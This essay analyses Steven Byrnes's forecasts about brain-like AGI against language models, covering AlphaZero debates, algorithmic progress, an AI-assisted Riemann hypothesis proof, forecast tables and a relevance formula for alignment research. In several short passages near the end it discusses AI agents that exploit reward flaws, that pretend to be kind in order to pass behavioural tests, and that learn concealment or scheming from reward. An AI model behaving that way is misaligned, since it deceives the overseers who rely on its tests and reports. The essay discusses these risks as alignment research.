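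Byrnes bases this partly on AlphaZero, which had to progress from random moves to the level of a skilled human but then needed little extra work to go far beyond it. He expects a brain-like AGI to have a similarly slow start. Before many people took notice, it would have to learn language from scratch and then do intellectual work that language models can't. He thinks anything capable of blocking superintelligence would have blocked those earlier achievements too. Developers could then make the system faster, give it more simulated neurons or run many copies.

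Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with figures from a training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between the 15th and 40th hours, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. He thinks a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and estimates that getting from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more computing power. Computer Go programs had also taken years to move through the range of human skill.

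AlphaZero's climb happened after its designers had a working algorithm, so it is evidence about training time but gives little idea of how long researchers would need to turn a mediocre version of the cortex's algorithm into a good one. Greenblatt expects the mediocre version to come first, running on a large cluster of chips and perhaps combined with a language model. He thinks such a system could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

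Byrnes doubts that adding imitation would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, so she asks what he means. He argues that a module that made her repeat it in similar situations would probably interfere with her learning. Greenblatt answers that language models get better at many things by training on random code, and that engineers would find some way to use human data even if the brain doesn't use it that way.

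Another reader argued that evolution keeps only changes that help by themselves, so a system with some of the brain's innovations should already be useful. Byrnes accepts that partial versions could work but doesn't expect them to do anything impressive that language models can't already do. The short gap he predicts therefore depends partly on when he starts measuring it. The better language models get, the later a brain-like system will seem impressive, and the less work will be left after that.

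### Why nobody has found it yet

AI companies may have missed a much better method despite spending billions of dollars looking for one, because valuable technologies occasionally arrive many years later than they could have. Byrnes concedes that such delays are rare, but gives wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as examples. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

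In 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He argued that a problem can resist experts for a long time even if its solution isn't complicated, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. He also predicts that language models will help find the brain-like algorithm only as ordinary research tools, like Google or programming software. He says he isn't sure he would care if he were wrong about that, because his concern is what happens after the discovery.

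### Whether progress needs many small improvements

A new algorithm might also need years of refinement. Researchers have estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which suggests a long series of discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from that period in small training runs and found that together they improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10.

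MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) names two: the transformer, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM, and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against the amount of training data. If a transformer were 10 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 scale and 100 times at 2025 scale, the usual way of measuring would show a tenfold improvement over those years even with no change to the algorithm.

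Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have added up to less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He checked this against Karpathy's nanochat, which matches OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data.

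Byrnes takes the history of language models as modest support for the view that researchers soon get close to a method's limit. If so, a working brain-like algorithm wouldn't need thousands of person-years of refinement. But the same history includes ideas whose full value appeared only in very large training runs. Byrnes thinks a brain-like algorithm would avoid this problem because it would need so little computing power, a claim his critics dispute.

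### Learning from years of experience

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles of data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons are unfair, because the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world.

The essay cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could not recognise objects such as ladders and keys. People finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the hardest version. The essay also estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a frontier model's training text contains.

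The brain also has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest language models have parameters, and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. Most of the essay's explanations for human learning involve more computation, so the author thinks training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer graphics card.

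Byrnes replied that he had never meant to ignore the teenager's earlier life, and that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The author estimated a 60% chance that a hugely scaled-up version of a current game-playing algorithm, with about two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person.

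Byrnes also pointed out that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, makes a similar point about deaf and blind people's fluid intelligence, their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that the amount of sensory data doesn't explain human intelligence. But blind people spend years moving around and learning from others, so a brain-like AGI may need a long education too. Byrnes expects that it will, and that it will learn at more than 100 times human speed.

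### Whether machine learning already has the cortex's secrets

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, takes nearly the opposite view of the cortex. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* quoted him as writing that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader added that several rival architectures perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that scale matters more than design. The reader thinks people expect the brain's algorithm to be simpler than deep learning only because they don't know what it is.

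Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that this doesn't fit the anatomy and physiology of the cortex, which is one reason to doubt Millidge's view. Newer theories reduce the mismatch. In one theory, from the University of Oxford, the cortex's layers suit self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own input, as a language model does in pretraining. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* (2026) describes another, in which cortical neurons use local signals to learn patterns that unfold over time, such as speech. Experimenters still have to find out whether the cortex learns in either of these ways.

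Even if the brain uses a different learning rule, that rule may not be better for computers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that biologically plausible alternatives to backpropagation don't match it on large AI tasks, probably because they have to work within the limits of living cells. In his reply to that essay, Byrnes relied on other differences between brains and language models: brains keep learning, plan with model-based reinforcement learning and don't turn observations directly into behaviour. He also thinks cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

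A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that includes the striatum, thought the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same job, building a predictive model of the world. On this view, language models lack an equivalent of the rest of the brain. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks AI researchers already know about the useful parts outside the cortex and use them where they help. If the reader is right, AGI could come from adding parts such as a critic and innate drives to a language model. A sudden jump would then be less likely, but Byrnes's work on drives might become useful sooner.

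### What researchers are building

The systems closest to Byrnes's description play games. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised only inside its own simulation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself, and that it did much better than earlier systems trained on 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, gets about two hours of play on each Atari game. It beat the human score on 15 of 26 games, but on one that requires long exploration it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a human.

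Both systems combine a learned world model with a value function trained on reward, so they would pass Byrnes's rough test. But they are still far from what he has in mind, because they learn within narrow game worlds from rewards that people have chosen, and Dreamer 4's world model is itself a transformer.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks language models are the wrong route to AGI. His 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, combines a learned world model, a planner, a fixed set of innate costs such as pain and hunger, and a critic that learns to predict those costs. Asterisk notes how much this overlaps with Byrnes's account of the brain. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in 2025, tests the world model and planning but has no innate costs or critic. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours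 of robot recordings, and robot arms could use it to plan how to pick up unfamiliar objects.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describes agents that keep learning over long periods and get rewards from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam scores. These agents would be brain-like in that they rely on reward and learn continually. But their rewards would depend on results in the world, so Byrnes would call the rewards behaviourist and expect them to lead to scheming. The essay proposes a research programme, and its evidence comes mostly from earlier systems that worked in games and mathematics.

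Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work, is more interested in the brain's rewards than in its learning algorithm. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals. An animal rewarded only for surviving and reproducing would get the signal too late to learn from it, so evolution produced many intermediate rewards for things like play and exploration.

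Young songbirds are one of his examples. They memorise an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When a bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song without changing it. The reward depends on a comparison inside the brain, as it does in Byrnes's account of human social drives.

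Of the three proposals, Marblestone's treats reward in the most brain-like way, but it is a plan for neuroscience and has not yet produced an AI system. He thinks it would require very large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years. He also disagrees with Byrnes about what AI lacks. Byrnes thinks most of the brain's advantage in ability comes from its undiscovered learning algorithm, and he wants to copy human drives for safety.

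### How far away a new paradigm might be

Byrnes usually estimates that brain-like AGI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, though he says nobody knows. Getting from the first language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 took five years, including the time to build huge data centres, which he thinks brain-like AGI wouldn't need. He doubts researchers are close enough to build it in under five years, but doesn't rule it out.

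One of his readers saw no strong reason to expect such a discovery in the next five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another replied that researchers can now afford to experiment at the right scale. A training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the second reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

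In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. His figures fit the formula

chance of a breakthrough within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last breakthrough of that size. The transformer was nine years old, so another advance as big would have a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the 25% point is about five years away. He expects the real wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

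These estimates count against the assumption that a new paradigm must be decades away. They are weak evidence for any particular date, since each rests on one past discovery. They also give the chance of an advance as important as the transformer, and such an advance might still not be enough for AGI.

Alexander expects a new method to spread quickly once somebody finds it. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. He also thinks the leading laboratories won't risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who publish experiments with toy models and could carry on without the laboratories' money.

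## Whether language models will reach general intelligence first

If language models can reach AGI without a brain-like algorithm, AI companies won't need one. In June 2025, Byrnes predicted that language models would never reach AGI. Since then, they have improved more than almost anyone expected and have solved the mathematical problem he gave as an example of something hard.

### The forecast and the company test

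Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models would not scale to superintelligence, even with training on images and sound, RLVR, or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and "not with anything else, not soon, not ever". He stated this as a belief without arguing for it there, said he could be wrong, and expected everyone to find out quite soon. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead saw language models on a smooth path to superintelligence.

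His test for AGI is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He predicted that language models would never manage projects like this. He compared them to imaginary humans who can do parts of running a company but, unlike real humans, need angels to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together.

No AI has passed the test, but a pass would take years to show. A company that took in $1 million in its first year and tripled its revenue every year would need more than six further years to reach $1 billion. If a model released this autumn could pass, its company would look like any other start-up today. Shorter tests of sustained work give some idea of how far AI has to go. In one exam, each task has five linked assignments, and the best system finished all five in fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

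It is also unclear what would count as a language model. Suppose developers took a pretrained model, let it keep updating its weights, added a critic, and trained it for years on running businesses. If it passed, Byrnes's opponents would say a language model had done it. Byrnes could answer that its ability now came from reinforcement learning, though the phrase "not with anything else" seems to make that answer hard to defend. The forecast is easiest to judge if "language model" covers any system that starts from text pretraining and keeps the resulting network as its main part.

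### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes gives the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, as an example of a problem that can defeat experts for a long time. It is the conjecture that all the zeros of a particular function lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes the method as patient prompting of an unreleased model. Few people expected it. In August, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots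 have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at a dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure, because AI had already proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and they later moved their estimate to around 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

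Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It ran to about 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran every file through Lean's own checker. He then ran an independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and statements that the theorems depend on. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports no errors, whereas an error rate of one per 100,000 definitions and statements would have produced about 15.

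The proof undermines Byrnes's example. The problem did resist clever people for 167 years, but it was then solved within about six weeks of the first step on Alpöge's timeline, a result that OpenAI published on 6 October. If the brain's algorithm is a similar case, researchers' long failure to find it is now weaker evidence of how long it will remain undiscovered.

### How much of the work was Claude's

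Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that current AI could not have produced it alone, and that AGI wouldn't have needed an exceptionally talented mathematician to guide it.

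Alpöge himself, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives Claude more of the credit. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he found the right setting to try this in. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and suggested steps that left him in awe. He admits that he hasn't yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof.

Other recent results have a similar division of labour. In mid-November the physicist Nathaniel Craig published work on defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. He supplied a strategy for refining the grid, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results.

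These people do part of the job of Byrnes's angels. They choose the project and point the model in a promising direction, but they no longer need to keep it on track at every stage. Their role is much smaller than the one Byrnes described in 2025, but his test doesn't allow any such help.

### Whether the ideas were new

Byrnes's deeper claim is that language models can't build a new field of knowledge, which he illustrated with a model that had never seen linear algebra. This claim is compatible with almost any success that recombines what people already know. Whether the proof is evidence against it therefore depends on whether the proof's ideas are new or recombine existing ones.

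Alpöge calls it a descendant of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's method proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, where the problem comes down to counting points. It constructs a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point to be counted. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating. Nobody knew how to adapt the method to the ordinary whole numbers, because that would require something like differentiating them.

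Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link imitates one repetition. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, which makes 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both in the literature, and Rubinstein's guide to the proof lists the published results the proof uses. But Alpöge describes one of the two ideas he set out to combine as "new and shocking", and he says the Fourier-analytic ideas in the simplified problem were also new. If this is recombination, so is most of the best human mathematics. However, Claude has not created a subject here whose basic concepts were missing from its training data, which is what Byrnes says it can't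 do.

The proof bears more directly on Byrnes's argument that a relay of people who forget everything after an hour could never develop a new science through their notes. In six weeks, a person and a model whose weights probably stayed fixed built a structure of more than a million interlocking statements. A model starting a new session could trust every statement that had passed the checker without understanding how it was proved. Such checking helps much more with accumulated errors than with missing concepts, but Byrnes had counted both as obstacles.

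More may become clear once people understand the proof. Marcus complains that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics. Alpöge expects massive simplifications, and within a week Luke Sernau and collaborators had shortened the proof by a factor of more than 200, to about 76,000 lines. Byrnes's remark that many proofs look elegant in hindsight may still apply to this one.

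One famous result could be a fluke, so it helps to look at results across mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI and people had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The best earlier year had seen four. The analysis also examined whether AI mainly searches for counterexamples, which could require more persistence than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade, so AI seems to be doing roughly the same mix of work as human mathematicians.

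But a list of open problems can't measure the invention of concepts, because somebody has already stated each problem in terms that mathematicians understand. A colleague of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made this point less carefully, saying that AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026), he replies that problems take years to acquire such prestige, while the best models have been capable of independent research for less than a year. His reply partly answers Byrnes too. A new field also takes years to prove its worth, so not seeing one by December 2026 is weak evidence that language models can't produce one.

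### Problems with an answer to check

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI's ability to build AI.

The results from November 2026 fit this quite well. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, settling a 1979 conjecture, and Lean verified both proofs. In the same week Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who works at OpenAI, published a quantum theory of gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra using about 400 million tokens. No program can check whether the theory describes the universe, and physicists are still arguing about it.

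Running a company is more like the physics than the proofs. A founder waits months to learn whether customers will pay, then can't be sure whether the product, the price or the economy was responsible, and can't repeat the year to find out. Byrnes's test is therefore hard in the places where checking helps language models least, and the Riemann proof doesn't show that they are nearly ready to pass it. But they may not need to learn business the way they learned mathematics, since a good part of running a company is writing code, answering customers and reading contracts, which models already do.

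AI research is somewhere between the two. An experiment shows within hours or weeks whether a change lowered a model's error, but choosing which experiments are worth the computing power takes judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

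Taken at face value, this estimate counts against the view that language models are nearing their limits. But it covers well-specified tasks, where checking works best. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't easily judge how sound the estimate is. Doubling the speed of progress on well-specified tasks would bring AGI closer only if the remaining abilities are of the same kind, or if faster AI research finds a way to produce the others.

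### What Byrnes holds now

Byrnes (2026) returned to the subject on 4 December, two weeks after the Riemann proof, in his annual review, *My AGI safety research*. He describes his main threat model as the same one he has had since 2019, in a part he labels as copied from the previous year with minor updates.

In both the December 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* and the new one, his central claims are that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

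Byrnes has also kept his explanation of how language models work. In July 2026, he published a post titled *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. By then, the growth of reinforcement learning had made that case much harder to argue than in 2025.

It isn't unreasonable for him to keep the central claim. He didn't say that language models couldn't prove famous theorems, and nothing in the 2026 record shows one doing a long, open-ended project without people. But "never" was a strong prediction, and the gap it depends on has narrowed as models have begun to work longer without help, build on their own earlier results, and speed up the research that produces their successors. Someone who shared his view in June 2025 should probably be less confident of it today, even though the company test still stands.

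Under the company test, both sides could claim to be right for most of a decade. His position would be easier to assess with a test that could produce evidence against it sooner. He has suggested some that could do so within months, such as the one with recordings that stop while the learner is still improving.

### What other forecasters expect

Many others shared Byrnes's view in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report on the future of AI research published that March, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling, so someone who expected language models to reach AGI with one or two new methods could have given the same answer as Byrnes.

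In June 2024, before the first reasoning models, François Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because language models had drawn attention and money away from other research. Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems, saw the models as applying memorised patterns, with little ability to adapt to something new. That description has become less complete as the use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has grown.

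Patel's doubts are about learning on the job. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, from June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He thought current models were held back by their inability to build up experience, but he didn't claim that fixing this would require a new kind of AI. He is closer to Herd on how general intelligence will be reached, since Herd expects developers to add memory and planning to language models.

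By late 2026, many people expected AGI much sooner. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in an interview recorded in June that he expected full-blown superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Mowshowitz wrote on 19 November, in *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026), that if trends continued, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also might not. VentureBeat reports that on 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought forward his forecast for AGI, which he had kept nearly the same for almost two decades. *AI in 2025*, a broader review from the end of that year, found that well-known figures put AGI 2 to 20 years away, if one allows for other paradigms.

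Past accuracy gives some reason to listen to people with shorter timelines. In October 2026, the AI writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have good records on other subjects, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

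Progress has been slower than the boldest forecast, however. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027, came out in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's final stretch would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would finish around the end of 2028 by the same arithmetic.

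These scores compare predictions with benchmarks, revenue and similar measures. They show that people tended to underestimate how quickly language models would improve at what they were already doing. A forecaster could have been right about every benchmark and still be wrong about whether the models lack something essential. But this gives Byrnes's side little support, because several things that models supposedly lacked in 2024 turned out to require only more training.

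### If a language model finds the brain's algorithm

Language models could also invent the kind of AI that replaces them. Byrnes gave two replies to this possibility in *Foom & Doom 1*.

His first was that language models would be just another research tool, like Google. This comparison is now a poor one, because a language model can suggest the decisive step in a proof and then get ahead of the mathematician using it, which a search engine can't do. If METR is right, language models have also caused most of a large speed-up in one company's research.

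It is harder to judge whether language models' strengths suit this search. A checker can pass or fail a candidate proof, but a candidate for the brain's algorithm has to run and learn for a while before anybody can tell if it is any good. Byrnes's own estimates imply that this testing would take surprisingly little computing power. If a full training run takes ten data-centre chips and two weeks, a company with 10,000 spare chips could test 1,000 candidates at a time, or about 26,000 a year. But he also thinks partial versions of the algorithm would do nothing impressive, so 26,000 failures might give the searchers almost no idea which ones were close.

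Language models trying to work out the brain's learning method would probably have some guidance. Researchers can already compare learning algorithms by how few hours of play they need to master a game, and a partial version of the brain's method might do well on that measure long before it was commercially useful. Language models could run such comparisons continuously. They could also read the neuroscience literature, which contains dozens of conflicting theories about the layers of the cortex, and turn each theory into a working program.

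Byrnes's second reply was that he might not care, because nearly all alignment researchers are already working on the world before the new paradigm. That is a sensible way to divide the work, and his worries about brain-like AGI don't depend on who invents it. But if language models make the discovery, and not the independent researchers Byrnes expects, it is more likely to happen inside a large AI company, perhaps in secret, with thousands of AI researchers ready to improve the first version. That could further shorten the time between an interesting result and a superintelligence, which Byrnes already thinks would be short.

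Language models might also be better at building such a system than at making it safe. A learning algorithm that works gets higher scores, so success is easy to check. No tool can check that a reward function produces real kindness the way Lean checks a proof, because an agent that only pretends to be kind can pass the same behavioural tests. If AI advances fastest where results are easy to check, work on the drives could fall further behind work on the learning algorithm.

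### The probabilities people have stated

Few forecasters separate when AGI will arrive from what kind of AI it will be. The table gives the clearest statements about each route to AGI.

| Who and when | Route | Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, June 2025 | Language models | Never superintelligence, though he could be wrong | They lack the core of human intelligence, and no addition will supply it |
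| AAAI survey, March 2025 | Scaled-up current methods | Unlikely or very unlikely to reach AGI, according to 76% | More of the same, without important new methods |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Language models that automate AI research | Superintelligence by mid-2029 at 65% of the original pace | Trends hold, and AI research speeds itself up |
| Patel, June 2025 | Unspecified | 50% by 2032 for AI that learns any office job as people do | Somebody solves learning on the job |
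| Byrnes, June 2025 | Brain-like AGI | Probably 5 to 25 years | Somebody finds the algorithm, which then needs little computing power |
| Alexander, May 2026 | A new breakthrough as big as the transformer | 25% within three years, 50% within nine | The time since the last one is a guide to the next |

The 76% is a share of respondents, not a 76% chance. Alexander's figures are for a breakthrough that might not be brain-like. None of these forecasts gives a probability that language models will reach general intelligence before a brain-like system does.

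If language models can reach AGI at all, they will probably do it first. People who believe they can tend to expect success within a few years, and Byrnes doubts that anyone will build brain-like AGI in under five. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that language models can reach AGI and, if they can, a 10% chance that a brain-like system would get there first. A rough estimate of the chance that language models come first is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Halving the 60% would lower the estimate to 27%, while doubling the 10% would lower it only to 48%.

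The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether language models can reach AGI. Byrnes says they never will, while *AI 2027* assumes they will. The evidence from 2026 supports a higher probability than was reasonable in mid-2025, but not one close to 100%. The 10% in the example is also less certain than the example suggests. Better language models would speed up the search for their replacement, so progress that makes them more likely to reach AGI also makes them more likely to be overtaken.

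## How much the research is worth when the route is uncertain

Nobody knows which kind of AI will reach general intelligence first, or how much of Byrnes's work would still apply if it were a language model. Someone deciding whether to study innate drives has to weigh both uncertainties together. Nobody seems to have published a formula for this, so the following one is only an illustration:

relevance = p + (1 − p) × q × a

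p is the chance that brain-like AI comes first, and q is the chance that, if it doesn't, language models end up getting most of their behaviour from reward. a is the share of the drive research that would then apply to them. The table keeps q at 0.5 and a at 0.3. Its middle row uses the earlier example in which language models had a 54% chance of coming first, and assumes that brain-like AI has the remaining 46%.

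| View of the future | p | Relevance | Part that comes from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models will probably win | 0.10 | 0.235 | 57% |
| Nearly even | 0.46 | 0.541 | 15% |
| Close to Byrnes's view | 0.90 | 0.915 | 2% |

With these values of q and a, more than half of the relevance comes from language models whenever p is below about 13%. People who are confident in language models should therefore care more about how much of the research carries over than about when brain-like AI will arrive. Raising a from 0.3 to 0.6 would increase the relevance in the top row from 0.235 to 0.37.

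Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, takes that branch seriously. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he finds it increasingly unlikely that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model. He worries more about rewarding models for results on long tasks that affect the world. Two years earlier, he had put the chance of a catastrophe from such training at 20% to 25%. That figure isn't an estimate of q, because a model could become mainly reward-driven without causing a catastrophe.

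The formula ignores how many people already work on each problem. Byrnes's "diplomatic" reason for studying brain-like AGI is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different forms, and far fewer are preparing for the brain-like one. Suppose 95 researchers work on language models and five on brain-like AI. One more person would increase the brain-like group by 20% and the language-model group by about 1.05%, a 19-fold difference. If equal percentage increases do equal good, the extra person should join the brain-like group even at a relevance of 0.235.

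They may not do equal good, though, because relevant research can still fail. At the end of 2025 Byrnes compared his year's work on alignment to wading through waist-deep mud. He had found neuroscience easier, because its questions certainly have answers and there is experimental evidence to help find them. His biggest worry about copying human social instincts was that they may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody has too much power. He doubted that an AGI could be kept in anything like those conditions.

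Brain-like systems could also matter if they came second. If language models reached AGI in 2029 and someone built a more powerful brain-like system in 2031, the second system's drives could still determine the outcome.

### Working before the danger is visible

*Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers need to work out how to align brain-like AI "before the new paradigm seems even relevant at all". Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive system and superintelligence, and his own sketch of the human social instincts took longer.

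Byrnes imagines developers who start with whatever reward function gets impressive results. When the AI exploits a flaw in it, they switch the AI off, fix the flaw and try again. Reinforcement learning researchers have always worked this way, and it is safe as long as the AI is too weak to cause a disaster before they can switch it off. If the developers realise in time that this method will stop being safe, they may search the literature for a reward function and a training environment that would work for a stronger AI, and Byrnes wants them to find one.

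Byrnes doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever face immediate pressure to do the most important alignment research, so he doesn't expect the market to produce it. He also doesn't expect ordinary use to give much warning. Early versions of a brain-like agent would be worse than language models at almost everything, and engineers could spend their time improving the current version instead of preparing it for customers. The developers could choose to slow down only if they were far ahead and kept the algorithm secret, and Byrnes thinks this would gain them months at best.

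The urgency depends on that gap being short, which Greenblatt and others dispute. If a mediocre brain-like system came a few years before a superintelligent one, researchers could test reward functions on it, and work done in advance would save less time. That work would probably still save some, since a few years isn't long for a problem Byrnes has already spent several years on.

Early work also has to be possible without knowing the algorithm, and some of it is. The argument that punishing detected lies teaches concealment applies to any agent that learns from reward. A sympathy reward, however, would depend on detecting other people's feelings in a learned world model, and nobody knows what such a model would look like inside. Byrnes can study how the brain solves that problem, but he can't yet test a solution in the system that would use it.

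### The case for working on AI like today's

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, also argued for preparing early, but for "prosaic" AGI, which people would build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, which he thought was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research.

One of his reasons was that researchers could start straight away. They could already write a program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and adjustment, but they had no idea how to write one that would pursue human values. He thought that having the finished AGI might make them several times more efficient, but wouldn't help them work out how to begin.

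He also expected the work to be useful if AGI needed new ideas, because it would probably still use many of the same techniques. The share of prosaic research that would carry over to a new kind of AI, such as brain-like AI, is the reverse of a in the formula. Byrnes thinks that share is small, since he expects the new kind of AI to be much more prone to scheming and deception.

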